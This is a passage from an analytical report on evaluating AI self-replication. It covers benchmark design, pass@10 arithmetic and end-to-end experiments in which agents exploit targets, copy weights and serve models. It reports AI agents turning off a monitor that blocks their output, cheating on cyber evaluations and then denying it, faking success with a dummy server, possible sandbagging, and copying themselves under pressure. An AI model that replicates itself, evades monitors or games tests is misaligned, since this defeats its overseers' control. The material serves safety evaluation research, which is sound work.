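Most replication benchmarks divide replication into smaller tasks and score each one separately. They don't require an agent to find its own weights or carry out a whole replication. Small tasks are easier to run safely, and they produce useful results even when no agent can complete the full process. But it is hard to tell what the scores on separate tasks imply about an agent's ability to replicate itself.

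### The tests of 2023 and 2024

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes an early set of tests from ARC Evals, a nonprofit that later became METR. The tests were for "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. The researchers gave simple agents 12 tasks chosen to be easier than real replication, reasoning that an agent that fails an easier task probably can't do the harder one. The agents completed only the easiest of the 12.

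Some choices in that study still matter for reading later scores. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out weight theft. When a model refused a step, they overrode the refusal by hand so that reluctance would not look like inability. They also warned that the underlying models might be able to do more than the results showed. One agent never looked for the program that served as its harness, an early example of an agent neglecting facts about its own situation.

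Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with tests of what it called self-proliferation. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about DeepMind's work, Phuong (2024) describes the threat as an AI that maintains its own infrastructure and acquires enough resources to keep many instances of itself running. The documentation for a public version of the tests, *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, lists ten tasks. Two directly involve serving: installing a model and making inference more efficient. Others, such as setting up an email account and using a Bitcoin wallet, involve operating online.

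DeepMind ran each task from start to finish, but for tasks that agents almost never completed, it also used a second method, described in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators divide the task into ordered milestones. For each milestone, they set up the computer as if all the earlier ones were complete, then run the agent from that point several times, usually ten. An agent can therefore succeed at the fourth milestone even if it would never have got past the first by itself.

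If the agent failed all ten runs, a human expert helped it by choosing the best of several actions it suggested. If that failed too, the researchers wrote out a correct solution and measured how likely the model was to produce it. Phuong says these results together give the number of bits of help an agent needs to finish the task. Choosing one of eight suggestions, for example, supplies three bits. The number can fall as models improve even while the success rate is zero, and DeepMind hoped to use the trend to predict when agents would manage without help.

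### Working back from a replica

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2025, covers more of replication than either of these. The Institute chose the tasks with the same fault tree analysis it had used to identify the four required capabilities. It broke each capability down into what it requires, and stopped at tasks that were simple enough to measure.

One branch of such a tree might start with the replica's need for a machine. The agent can rent one, but this requires an account with a provider, and to open an account the agent must complete a sign-up form. Completing the form is a small enough step for evaluators to set as a task and score automatically. The AI Security Institute used this method in four domains to produce 20 task families, each containing several tasks that differ in difficulty or set-up. Its blog post gives the total number of tasks as 65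 in the text and 86 in a caption.

One example from each domain shows what the families are like:

| Domain | Example task | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a set of model weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Practical skill with files, networks and security |
| Replicating onto compute | Serve a set of weights and run an agent script on other machines, and see whether the copy can do the same | Practical serving skill |
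| Obtaining resources | Open an account with Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and phone checks | General knowledge of how providers work |
| Persistence | Build a system that coordinates a network of machines, following a fixed specification | Practical skill in running software over time |

A conventional fault tree also records how the branches combine, with an "and" gate where the outcome needs every branch and an "or" gate where any one is enough. For example, an agent that runs on an open-weight model can get the weights by either copying the files on its server or downloading them, so an "or" gate joins those two branches. Evaluators who test only one branch below an "or" gate can't conclude much from a failure there.

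*PropensityBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found no well-established taxonomy of self-proliferation and derived one from the behaviour of living things. Its seven capabilities include self-understanding, situational awareness, survival and "legacy preservation". Biology is a loose guide to software, and a fault tree gives a clearer reason for including each task. But the biological list includes self-knowledge, which isn't one of RepliBench's four domains.

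### What the tasks leave out

None of the example tasks requires an agent to find its own weights. In the weights task, the agent moves "a set of LLM weights" that the evaluators have put in a test environment. Even if it has to search for the files, it searches only a small system built for the test. The evaluators also supply the weights in the replication task.

The omission is hard to avoid because of how evaluators run these tests. The Institute runs RepliBench in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and normally reaches the model through the developer's API. The model's weights are therefore on the developer's machines, which the agent can't inspect. Testing whether the agent could find those machines would require the developer's own network or a realistic imitation of it.

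DeepMind's model installation task gives the agent even more. According to *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, evaluators add the machine's name and location and a valid Hugging Face access token to the task before the run starts. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the agents in Palisade's later experiment also knew which machines to target.

Supplying these facts makes sense if the aim is to measure serving skill alone, but with them supplied, a high score is evidence only of general serving knowledge and practical serving skill.

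DeepMind did test one kind of deployment-specific knowledge, but in a separate group of tasks it called self-reasoning. In Phuong's example, an agent has to write an angry email containing a swear word, while a monitoring program blocks any output that contains one. The agent succeeds only if it works out that the monitor applies to its own output and turns the monitor off. This requires learning a fact about its own harness, which is closer to finding its weights than anything in the self-proliferation list. However, the agent has a reason to suspect that the monitor exists, because the monitor affects what it can do, and it has no similar clue about the machine that holds its weights.

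### The scores

The Institute's first published results cover seven frontier models. The scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, but on only 9 when just the hardest version of each family was counted.

The models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent machines of a suitable size and make cryptocurrency payments. Choosing the size takes memory arithmetic that an agent can learn from documentation. The models did worst on identity checks, which they all failed, on getting weights past realistic defences, and on setting up robust agent deployments from scratch.

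Apart from the identity checks, which depended on producing convincing images, this looks like a gap between general knowledge and practical skill. The agents knew what hardware to rent but couldn't reliably get a lasting deployment to work on it. Task length could explain this equally well, because setting up a deployment takes more steps than renting a machine, and agents at the time did worse on all long tasks. Evaluators could separate the two explanations by giving agents a long task that needs no knowledge of serving and a short one that needs a lot.

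The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported a much-quoted rise in success rates, from below 5% for the best model of early 2023 to above 60% for two models by the summer of 2025. These figures are averages over ten repeats of each task, and they cover only 11 of the 20 families. They can't be compared with the earlier "15 out of 20", which uses pass@10, because an agent with a 60% chance on every attempt would have a pass@10 of 99.99%.

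An average of 60% is also a poor guide to the weakest step. An agent would get that score if it succeeded 60% of the time in all 11 families, but also if it always succeeded in six, succeeded 60% of the time in a seventh and always failed in the other four. In the second case, it couldn't replicate if any of those four were necessary. The true pattern is probably somewhere in between, since the same report finds that the five best models were good at obtaining compute and money but struggled to deploy themselves and keep access to their machines.

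The Institute's latest published RepliBench scores appear to be from the third quarter of 2025. They include no models released in 2026, and other tests suggest they are badly out of date. The Trends Report found that models rarely got past the early stages of a cyber range, a simulated network where an agent has to complete a long attack. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If all the steps were equally hard and the agent had one chance at each, this would require a success rate of about 98.4% per step. Ten attempts are few, and the range doesn't test model serving, but length alone was no longer the obstacle it had been a year earlier.

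### What a pass@10 of 50% requires

Suppose that an agent has the same chance *p* of success on every attempt at a task, and that one attempt doesn't affect another. It fails all ten attempts with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

Setting this to 50% gives *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. An agent can therefore reach the Institute's threshold while failing 14 attempts out of 15.

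For a family of several tasks, 6.7% is the lowest average single-attempt success rate consistent with that score. An agent that always succeeded on half the tasks and never on the others would also have a pass@10 of 50%, but its average single-attempt success rate would be 50% too. An agent with this score could therefore be unreliable on every task or completely reliable on half of them, and these two agents would behave very differently in a real attempt.

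Pass@10 is a reasonable measure if the agent can recognise a failure and easily try again. An agent that downloads a damaged file can compare checksums and download it again. Other failures are much harder to recover from. One of the Fudan agents killed its own model server, which ended its run, and an agent that sets off an alarm may not be able to try again.

The cost of failure matters even more when several steps have to succeed in a row. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare two extremes. Under "full reset", any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. Under "full progress retention", a failure costs the agent one attempt and nothing else. Take four steps, each with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt:

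| Attempts and what a failure costs | Chance of completing all four steps |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each step | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |
| 40 attempts in total, starting again after every failure | Less than 0.08% |
| Up to 10 attempts at each step, keeping progress | 6.25% |
| 40 attempts in total for use on any step, keeping progress | 28% |

The agent has the same ability in every row, but its chance of finishing varies by a factor of about 14,000. Multiplying four pass@10 scores of 50% gives the third row. The last row is higher because an agent that gets through one step quickly can use the attempts it saved on another.

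In real replication, some failures leave earlier progress intact and others destroy it. If the server fails to start, the weights already transferred stay on the new disk. If the provider suspends the account, the agent loses the machine and everything on it. Estimating the chance of replication from component scores therefore requires knowing how much progress each kind of failure would destroy, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

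The table also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next, which is doubtful for knowledge because the same fact often helps at several steps. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an extreme case, in which a hidden condition set at the start of a run determines whether all its attempts succeed or all fail. If the condition held half the time, an evaluator who tested four steps separately would measure 50% on each and multiply them to get 6.25%, but the agent would complete the whole task half the time. Repeated attempts within a run wouldn't help either, since an agent that lacked the crucial fact would still lack it on the next attempt.

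### When a failed part rules out the whole

The AI Security Institute claims that, under its account of how replication works, an AI model that can't perform all of RepliBench's tasks probably can't replicate autonomously. It intends this as evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In a safety case, a developer could argue that a model poses no risk of replication because it lacks one of the necessary abilities.

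The reasoning is valid if replication needs every component, if the real version of each component is at least as hard as the test, and if a failed test shows that the model can't do the task. Each condition has exceptions.

An agent can sometimes replicate without a component it failed. Models did some of their worst work on identity checks, and the Institute concluded that these checks would keep them out of the ordinary financial system "without human enablers". But an agent that already uses its operator's cloud account doesn't need to open one. Similarly, an agent that can't get weights past a developer's defences can still download a public model.

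An agent could also spread without copying any weights. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that OpenClaw and similar agents consist of about 50 kilobytes of text files, which tell a model how to behave and what to pursue. The weights of Palisade's larger Qwen model take up more than two million times as much space. Such an agent could copy its files to a new machine and keep using the same model. The copy would not be a replica in the sense used here, but it could still cause some of the harms people worry about, and failing RepliBench's weights tasks would not show that an agent is unable to spread this way.

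The tests are mostly easier than the real tasks, which supports the Institute's inference, since an agent that can't get past a simplified defence is unlikely to get past a real one. The persistence example is an exception because it requires the agent to meet a fixed specification, and an agent that couldn't build that particular system might manage with a cruder one.

### Failures that don't show inability

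An agent may also fail because of its harness. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving one leading model's harness by changing its instructions and tools, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. In a separate comparison on software engineering tasks, the Institute found that the best outside harnesses had raised average success by almost 40% in late 2024. Phuong says DeepMind's efforts to get more out of its models raised scores by something like another 30% within a few weeks. The Institute accepts that it may be underestimating what models can do, since it doesn't always build a special harness and often can't train the model further.

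*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a harness that splits a long puzzle into single steps and gives each one to a fresh agent. A single agent's errors tend to accumulate as a task gets longer, but MAKER's error rate per step hardly changed as the puzzle grew, and some small models did about as well as more advanced ones. On the face of it, a weak model could complete a replication with the same kind of harness.

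The puzzle is unusually suited to this treatment, however. Every agent had a known strategy for moving the disks in its prompt, and the correct move is known at each step. Nobody can list the steps in advance for starting a server on an unfamiliar machine, because the next step depends on which error appears. A harness that contained the steps for one set-up would supply the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. An agent that fails might succeed with a better harness, which is a good reason to leave a wide margin when interpreting failures, but this result doesn't show that a harness can replace practical skill.

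A model may also fail because it doesn't try. Besides the avoidance described earlier, the AI Security Institute saw some models notice that they were in a simulation and refuse to continue, and others end their runs early despite instructions not to. Kinniment and colleagues could override outright refusals. A model that quietly skips part of a task is harder to correct, because the evaluator has to notice the omission first.

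Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, would be worse still. The Trends Report describes a search of more than 2,700 records of test runs, in which an automated monitor found no case of a model reasoning openly about doing badly on purpose. In a few cases, models realised they were being evaluated and acted differently. The search would miss a model that never wrote down its plan to underperform. Evaluators could check for this by giving the model the same technical work for an ordinary purpose, such as setting up a model server for a small company. If it succeeded there but failed the replication test, inability would be a poor explanation for the failure.

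Even honest failures are limited evidence of inability when there are only a few of them. If an agent had an 8.8% chance of success per attempt, it would still fail all ten runs at each of four milestones 2.5% of the time. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate, at 97.5% confidence, what those forty failures imply about the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of completing the task stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts. If it keeps its progress, that limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no alternative route exists and that the agent never does better in a real run than it did from the evaluators' prepared states, and the test can't confirm either assumption.

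The Institute's conclusion was still reasonable for the models of early 2025. They failed in several domains, and lasting replication always requires keeping a deployment running. The safety case would have been weak if it had depended on identity checks alone. It is also weak for any model that a developer has since improved or put in a better harness, so safety cases of this kind need frequent new tests.

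### Why passing every part is not enough

The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try.

One reason is the low threshold for passing, as the arithmetic above shows. An agent could pass all 20 families at a pass@10 of 50% and still have almost no chance of completing them in sequence if any failure ended the run. Even an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row.

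Higher scores wouldn't remove the problem, because component tests start from a clean state, with the right files in place and the earlier steps working. In a full run, the agent has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions, some of which may cause trouble only later. It might have rented a machine with just enough memory for the weights, leaving no room for the KV cache, or started the server without the settings for tool calls. A component test of the later step wouldn't reproduce these faults. In a full run, the agent also has to keep track of a much longer record of what it has done.

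Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The Trends Report describes something similar in biology, where models could find the right DNA sequences in a database but failed to join them in the correct order.

Starting from a prepared state can also make a step harder. An agent that starts halfway through has to find out which version of the runtime is installed and where the files are, which it would already know if it had set up the machine itself. For this reason, and because the steps draw on shared knowledge, component scores can underestimate an agent's chance of completing the whole task. Evaluators can't correct the scores with a fixed discount, because they don't know in advance whether the scores are too high or too low.

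An agent may pass a replication test by cheating. In tests reported in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), the Institute ran five leading models 475 times each and caught all five cheating. They looked up answers online, worked around network restrictions and probed the evaluation software. When asked about it afterwards, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. These were cyber tasks, so the results don't establish how often models cheat on replication tasks. An automatic scorer is easiest to fool when it checks only for a sign of success, such as a reply from the right address, because the agent could produce the reply without serving the model. Fudan's Llama agent tried something close to this when it started a dummy server in place of the model.

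## What end-to-end experiments show about serving skill

In an end-to-end test such as the Palisade experiment, a single run has to get from the first instruction to a working replica, so nobody has to guess how separate scores combine. Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got, which makes it possible to distinguish problems with serving a model from problems with earlier steps.

### The Palisade experiment

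Each run used two containers on a GPU server, connected by an isolated network. The agent worked in one container, and the other ran the target, a deliberately vulnerable web application. The agent had to gain control of the target and then get a model answering requests there, without human help.

Air and colleagues divide a run into eight milestones. The first four cover finding the target and gaining control of it. In the last four, the replication half, the agent finds the model's files on the machine where it started, copies them to the target, launches vLLM there and gets a response from the new server.

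The researchers tested four open-weight Qwen models and six closed models, three releases each from the Claude Opus and GPT-5 families. The Qwen agents copied their own weights, and the closed models all copied the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose files the researchers had put on the starting machine. The closed models are easier to compare because all six had to install the same model.

The Qwen agents worked in pairs. Once the first agent controlled the target, it had to launch a second agent, give it the login details, and tell it to copy the model. The researchers split the work so that neither agent would run out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The closed models had enough context to do both parts in one session.

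Across the main experiment and the chain replication runs, 517 of 1,153 runs ended early because the model refused. The success rates leave out these runs, which makes sense if the question is what a model can do. Leaving them out makes a large difference for GPT-5.4, which refused in 46 of its 82 runs. It produced a working replica in 33% of the runs it attempted, but in only 15% of all its runs.

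### Where the runs ended

The table shows how many runs reached each stage, excluding refusals. The last column gives the step where the most runs stopped after the agent had gained control of the target.

| Agent's model (runs) | Controlled target | Found files | Transferred weights | Started server | Got an answer | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (36) | 36 | 35 | 8 | 4 | 2 | Transfer, 27 runs |
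| Claude Opus 4.5 (37) | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 | Answer, 20 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (36) | 35 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 | Answer, 5 runs |
| GPT-5 (47) | 45 | 42 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Transfer, 22 runs |
| GPT-5.1 (85) | 77 | 78 | 22 | 1 | 0 | Transfer, 56 runs |
| GPT-5.4 (36) | 34 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 12 | Server, 17 runs |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (47) | 30 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | Files, 18 runs |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (25) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Files, 9 runs |
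| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (31) | 25 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | Files, 18 runs |
| Qwen3.6-27B (48) | 28 | 27 | 27 | 16 | 16 | Server, 11 runs |

GPT-5.1 succeeded at finding the files in one more run than at gaining control of the target, because an agent working alone can look for the files first.

All six closed models gained control of the target in at least 90% of their runs, but their final success rates ranged from 0% to 81%. Nearly all the difference between them therefore comes from the replication stage.

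The hardest step differed between models. Claude Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs and started a server in 26, but got an answer from only 6 of those servers. Opus 4.6, released three months later, got answers from 29 of the 34 servers it started. This step accounts for most of the improvement between the two releases. At Opus 4.5's rate of getting answers, Opus 4.6 would have completed about 8 runs instead of 29.

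The GPT models had more trouble starting a server. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 together transferred the weights 42 times but started only one server, which never answered. GPT-5.4 started only 12 servers from 29 transfers, but all 12 answered. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 in servers started may not reflect a difference in skill, because a server can crash while loading the weights, and small differences before the crash could decide whether a run counts as having launched vLLM. The number of servers that answered is a more reliable measure than the number started.

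The Qwen models' figures for finding the files are misleading. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B each failed 18 runs at this stage, but in 15 of those 18 the second agent never started, so those runs failed at delegation, before the search for the files began. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B found the files in none of the 9 runs that reached this stage, but Air and colleagues don't report separately how often its second agent started, so it's unclear whether the model searched for the files and failed to find them.

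### Serving skill on its own

A better measure of practical serving skill starts with the runs in which the weights had already reached the target. From that point, the agent only has to install the software, start the server and get it to answer:

| Agent's model | Weights on the target | Got an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 29 | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 16 | 59% |
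| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 12 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 6 | 19% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 together | 42 | 0 | 0% |

The table leaves out the two Qwen models that succeeded every time, because they reached this point in only 9 and 4 runs.

Qwen3.6-27B does better here than GPT-5.4, although their overall success rates are both 33%. However, its task was easier because it installed itself on one GPU, while GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times as large on two GPUs. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.6-27B's overall success rate is wide, from 22% to 47%.

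A lack of general serving knowledge doesn't easily explain these results. Opus 4.5 chose the right files, moved them and launched a suitable runtime 26 times, but failed to get an answer from 20 of the servers. It either didn't diagnose the problem or couldn't repair it in time, which suggests that it lacked practical skill. The milestones record how far a run got but not why it stopped, so some of the 20 failures could have another cause. Air and colleagues have published their run records, so other researchers could sort these failures by cause without repeating the experiment.

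### Replicas that have to do the same job

Chain replication tests the new server more thoroughly than a single question does, because the replica has to work as an agent through a long task. For most of these runs, Air and colleagues saved the state of a target after a successful replication and started new runs from it against another weak target.

Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The agents gained control of the later targets more often than the first, so the decline came from the replication stage. All 9 runs that transferred the weights against the first target ended with an answer from the copied model, compared with 16 of 38 against the later targets. If the success rate after transfer had been the same for every target, all 9 runs against the first would have succeeded in only about one in 670 experiments.

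One possible reason is that the later runs started from a machine that another agent had set up in its own way, which is less tidy to copy than one prepared by researchers. Another is that a few saved machines had faults, which would have affected every run that started from them. Either way, these agents had to work with the results of earlier decisions, which an agent in a component test does not have to do.

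The researchers also ran a chain on ordinary rented machines without containers. After one prompt on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy installed another in Finland, which installed one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. Each replica had to accept a long prompt and produce usable tool calls, so the chain is much stronger evidence that the servers were configured properly than a reply to a test question would be.

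This result comes from only one chain. If each copy had the 33% chance of success the model had in the main experiment, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time, so the run may have been lucky, or this set-up may have been easier.

### Running out of context or time

Air and colleagues write that when a run failed after the second agent had started, the usual cause was a full context window or a transfer timeout, "rather than capability limits". If that is right, the success rates understate what the models can do.

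The remark doesn't apply to the 215 runs in which a closed model controlled the target but never got an answer from a replica, because only the Qwen agents worked in pairs. It also doesn't apply to the runs in which the first Qwen agent failed to launch the second. Timeouts during the transfer can't explain the 11 runs that Qwen3.6-27B lost after its second agent had started, because the weights had reached the target in all 11.

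The remaining failures count against an agent's serving skill only if a more skilled agent would have avoided them under the same limits. Installing and starting a runtime can produce thousands of lines of messages, most of them irrelevant. An agent that reads every line fills its context, while an experienced engineer looks at the last few lines and searches for the error. Copying 119 GB can easily take longer than a harness allows for a single command, so an engineer would run the copy in the background.

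Managing limits like these is an ordinary part of getting a large model to run, so it makes sense to count it as a practical serving skill. An engineer who understood every component but always lost track halfway through an installation would not be good at installing models.

Some limits cause even a skilled agent to fail. If a run has to end after an hour and the weights take two hours to transfer over the network, no agent can succeed. Evaluators can tell which kind of limit they face by rerunning the task with more context or time. They can also check whether another agent succeeds under the original limits, which would mean the failure was avoidable.

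Palisade's remark is reasonable if it means that these failures would be easy to fix. A larger context window or a better harness might be enough, even if the model learned nothing more about serving. But an agent that spread today would take its model and harness with it, so its replicas would face the same limits or tighter ones. If an agent lowers the maximum request length to get a server to start, the replica has less context than the original and is more likely to run out when it attempts the next copy.

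The researchers had already solved part of the problem for the Qwen agents by dividing the work between two agents and telling the first when to launch the second. Without those instructions, an agent would have had to realise that it was going to run out of context and find a remedy.

### What the instructions supplied

Air and colleagues tried three versions of the second agent's task. In the first, they told the agent to use the weights and configuration on its current machine. In the second, they also named the model. In the third, they told the agent to examine its own deployment and reproduce it on the target. This version leaves the most for the agent to find out, since it has to identify the model and how it is served.

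Comparing the three versions could show how much a hint helps. If agents did equally well without the model's name, for instance, they were probably reading it from the files. But the published success rates combine the versions, so this comparison would also require checking the records.

All three versions identify the machine that the agent is running on and that holds its weights. As in the Fudan experiments, the agent doesn't need to search a larger system for them. The closed models' instructions likewise name the Qwen model and the machine that holds its files. A success rate of 81% in this experiment is good evidence of serving skill but no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could find its own weights.

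The instructions also tell agents to test that the new server answers. An agent that knew to do this without being told would have slightly more of the relevant skill than the experiment required. One version of the instructions, used for the closed models, also asks the agent to copy its harness, connect the copy to the new local server and give it a small coding task. That is a better test of a working agent than a single reply, but the last milestone doesn't require it.

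### Less familiar hardware

Every machine in the Palisade experiment had NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, and the agents served their models with vLLM. This is perhaps the best-documented combination, so the experiment can't show how well an agent would manage with other hardware or serving software.

In Zhou and Freeman's October 2026 study, which tested a wider range of equipment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. The nine included small NVIDIA Jetson boards, Apple computers, Intel Xeon servers, a Google TPU, an AMD accelerator and a PC with a gaming GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

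These machines need different drivers and libraries, and some need a different runtime. An agent that had only memorised the usual commands for an NVIDIA GPU would soon get stuck. This result is therefore better evidence of adaptable skill than success on any single machine. The model that achieved it is small enough to run on a personal computer.

It is also relevant to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's failure in the Palisade experiment. A smaller model from the same generation could set up inference on varied hardware when that was the whole task, so the 35-billion-parameter model may have had similar skill. Its Palisade runs didn't test this, because they all ended before it had located the files. The two experiments differ in too many ways to settle whether it had the skill.

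However, a count of hardware types doesn't measure how often a model succeeds. With enough attempts, a model that succeeds one time in ten on each type gets the same score as one that always succeeds. The equipment is also commercially available and publicly documented, so the result doesn't show that the model could solve a problem nobody had described before.

### A large model that installed a small one

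In Zhou and Freeman's other main test, the agent had to repeat the process across a network of eight cloud machines, each imitating an Android device. Each time it moved to the next machine, it had to transfer files and set up an inference server. According to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

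Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight machines in four of its five trials and seven in the fifth. That total of 39 out of a possible 40 is a much higher success rate than any in the Palisade experiment, but the task was simpler. All eight machines ran the same version of Android, so a procedure that worked on the first was likely to work on the others.

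GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself. GLM-5.2 has about 93 times as many parameters as Llama, and its weights take up more than a terabyte, so the imitation Android devices couldn't run it. It ran on a separate server throughout. If someone had switched off that server, the process would have stopped unless Llama could take over, which the test did not require.

The study therefore shows the two halves of the threat in different models. A small model set up inference on many kinds of hardware, and a very large model organised a sequence of installations. Tom's Hardware stresses that neither result proves a small model can spread across household devices by itself.

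### Advice and notes

Zhou and Freeman let some agents ask a larger model for help, but according to Tom's Hardware, the agents couldn't make meaningful use of it. This suggests that smaller models don't fail just because they lack a few facts. Open-weight models other than GLM-5.2 completed the sequence only when GLM-5.2 was directing them.

To benefit from an adviser, an agent has to notice that it has a problem, describe it accurately and carry out the advice. An agent that wrongly thinks its server is working has no reason to ask for help, and one that reports the wrong error will get advice about a different problem. Ryle would have expected something like this, because more facts don't much help an agent that can't tell when a fact applies.

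Advice may still help a small model despite this finding. If the agents rarely asked good questions, the test shows little about what they could have done with good answers. An agent wouldn't need to ask if a larger model watched it and stepped in when necessary, or went further and directed the whole sequence.

Notes from an earlier agent that had set up the same kind of machine might help more, because the reader doesn't have to know what to ask. They could also include details a general adviser wouldn't know, such as which version of a library worked.

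If notes did help, evaluators would still need to find out whether the notes supplied facts that let the agent solve problems itself or commands that it only had to repeat. They could test this by giving an agent notes from work on a different type of device. Facts about why something failed would often still be useful on the agent's own device, but most of the exact commands would not.

### What slow hardware does to the cost of mistakes

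Zhou and Freeman's television boxes show why this distinction matters. The two ran Gemma4-26B-A4B on the boxes and, according to Tom's Hardware, estimate that it would need 71 to 150 hours to set up inference on a new host, based on how much text models produced in the set-up experiments.

At 0.39 tokens per second, the boxes produce 1,404 tokens per hour. The estimate therefore corresponds to:

71 hours × 1,404 ≈ 100,000 tokens

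150 hours × 1,404 ≈ 210,000 tokens

This assumes the model spends all the time generating tokens. If the estimate also includes time spent reading input, the model would generate fewer tokens.

This much text isn't unusual for an agent working on a difficult installation. On a server that generated 50 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens would take 33 minutes and 210,000 would take 70, which is similar to the 30 to 60 minutes per replication in the Palisade experiment. The boxes would need days for the same work because they generate tokens more slowly.

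But because the boxes are slow, every gap in the agent's knowledge causes a longer delay. Suppose the commands that finally work come to 1,000 tokens. The boxes could write those in about 43 minutes, or 1% of the shortest estimate. Nearly all the remaining time would go into planning, trying things that fail and finding out why. A failed attempt that used 5,000 tokens would take less than two minutes on the faster server and more than three and a half hours on the boxes.

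Qwen3.5-9B would need an estimated 28 to 51 hours, or about 39,000 to 72,000 tokens if that estimate assumes the same 0.39 tokens per second. The smaller model would then need about a third as many tokens, which would matter a great deal on this hardware even if its success rate were no higher.

The context limit also becomes a problem again during long installations. An agent that kept 210,000 tokens of its own writing in one conversation would fill four-fifths of a 262,144-token limit, before counting anything it had read. It would probably have to summarise its work along the way, and a poor summary could lose details it needed next.

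Tom's Hardware raises the possibility of a hybrid in which ordinary code handles the routine steps and a model reasons only about the unexpected ones. This would remove most of the delay on a familiar type of device, though the model would still have to work through an unfamiliar one at its usual speed. The hybrid would also move knowledge from the model into the code, as in a classic worm, so a test of the model's serving skill would underestimate how fast the hybrid could spread.

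### When the cluster does the serving

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested agents in a setting that requires much less serving skill. They gave the agents access to a cluster managed by Kubernetes, an orchestration system that runs programs across a group of machines. Air and colleagues report that more than half of the models in that study tried to replicate themselves under operational pressure.

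To set up a service on Kubernetes, an engineer writes a description that specifies which packaged software to run, how much memory and how many accelerators it needs, where its files are and how many copies to run. Kubernetes then chooses machines with enough free capacity, starts the copies and replaces any that crash.

If an engineer has already written a deployment description for a model server, an agent with the right permissions can create another copy by changing one number in that description. The agent doesn't have to calculate how much memory the model needs, match a runtime to a driver or work out why a server won't answer, because the engineer did that when writing it. The existing service includes the weights and the software they need.

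A replica created this way can meet the same definition as one in the Palisade experiment, since it answers requests from a separate process. But creating the two takes very different abilities. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely got an answer from the servers it started in the Palisade experiment, but it might easily have changed a number in a cluster where serving already worked.

The Shanghai result is therefore mainly evidence about what agents choose to do. It is ambiguous even on that point, because engineers also normally add copies when a service is struggling with heavy traffic. An agent that does the same may be trying to preserve itself or may just be doing its job. Evaluators could learn more by giving the agent another way to handle the traffic and checking whether it still copied itself.

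An agent on a cluster still needs deployment-specific knowledge. If the cluster runs several models, the agent has to work out which service is its own, or it will copy the wrong one. But the cluster keeps a list of its services, so an agent that can read the list has far less to search through than one looking for files on thousands of machines. The operator also keeps control of the copies and can remove them by changing the replica count back.

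## Whether knowledge is what still limits replication

Claude Opus 4.6 got a model running on a newly captured machine in 81% of its attempts, so it seems to know most of what replication takes. That suggests an argument that knowledge is no longer what holds agents back:

1. General serving knowledge is public, and current models have most of it.
2. Practical serving skill is improving quickly.
3. An agent that still can't replicate therefore lacks access, money or hardware.

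Air and colleagues hold a similar view. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding servers with suitable GPUs that an agent can reach and break into. Albeu, an Albanian news site relaying a TechCrunch report, also describes obtaining and paying for servers as major remaining obstacles.

The argument leaves out deployment-specific knowledge. This omission hardly matters for an unmodified open-weight model, which an agent can download, but it is a serious gap for a closed model.

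### Which step is the bottleneck

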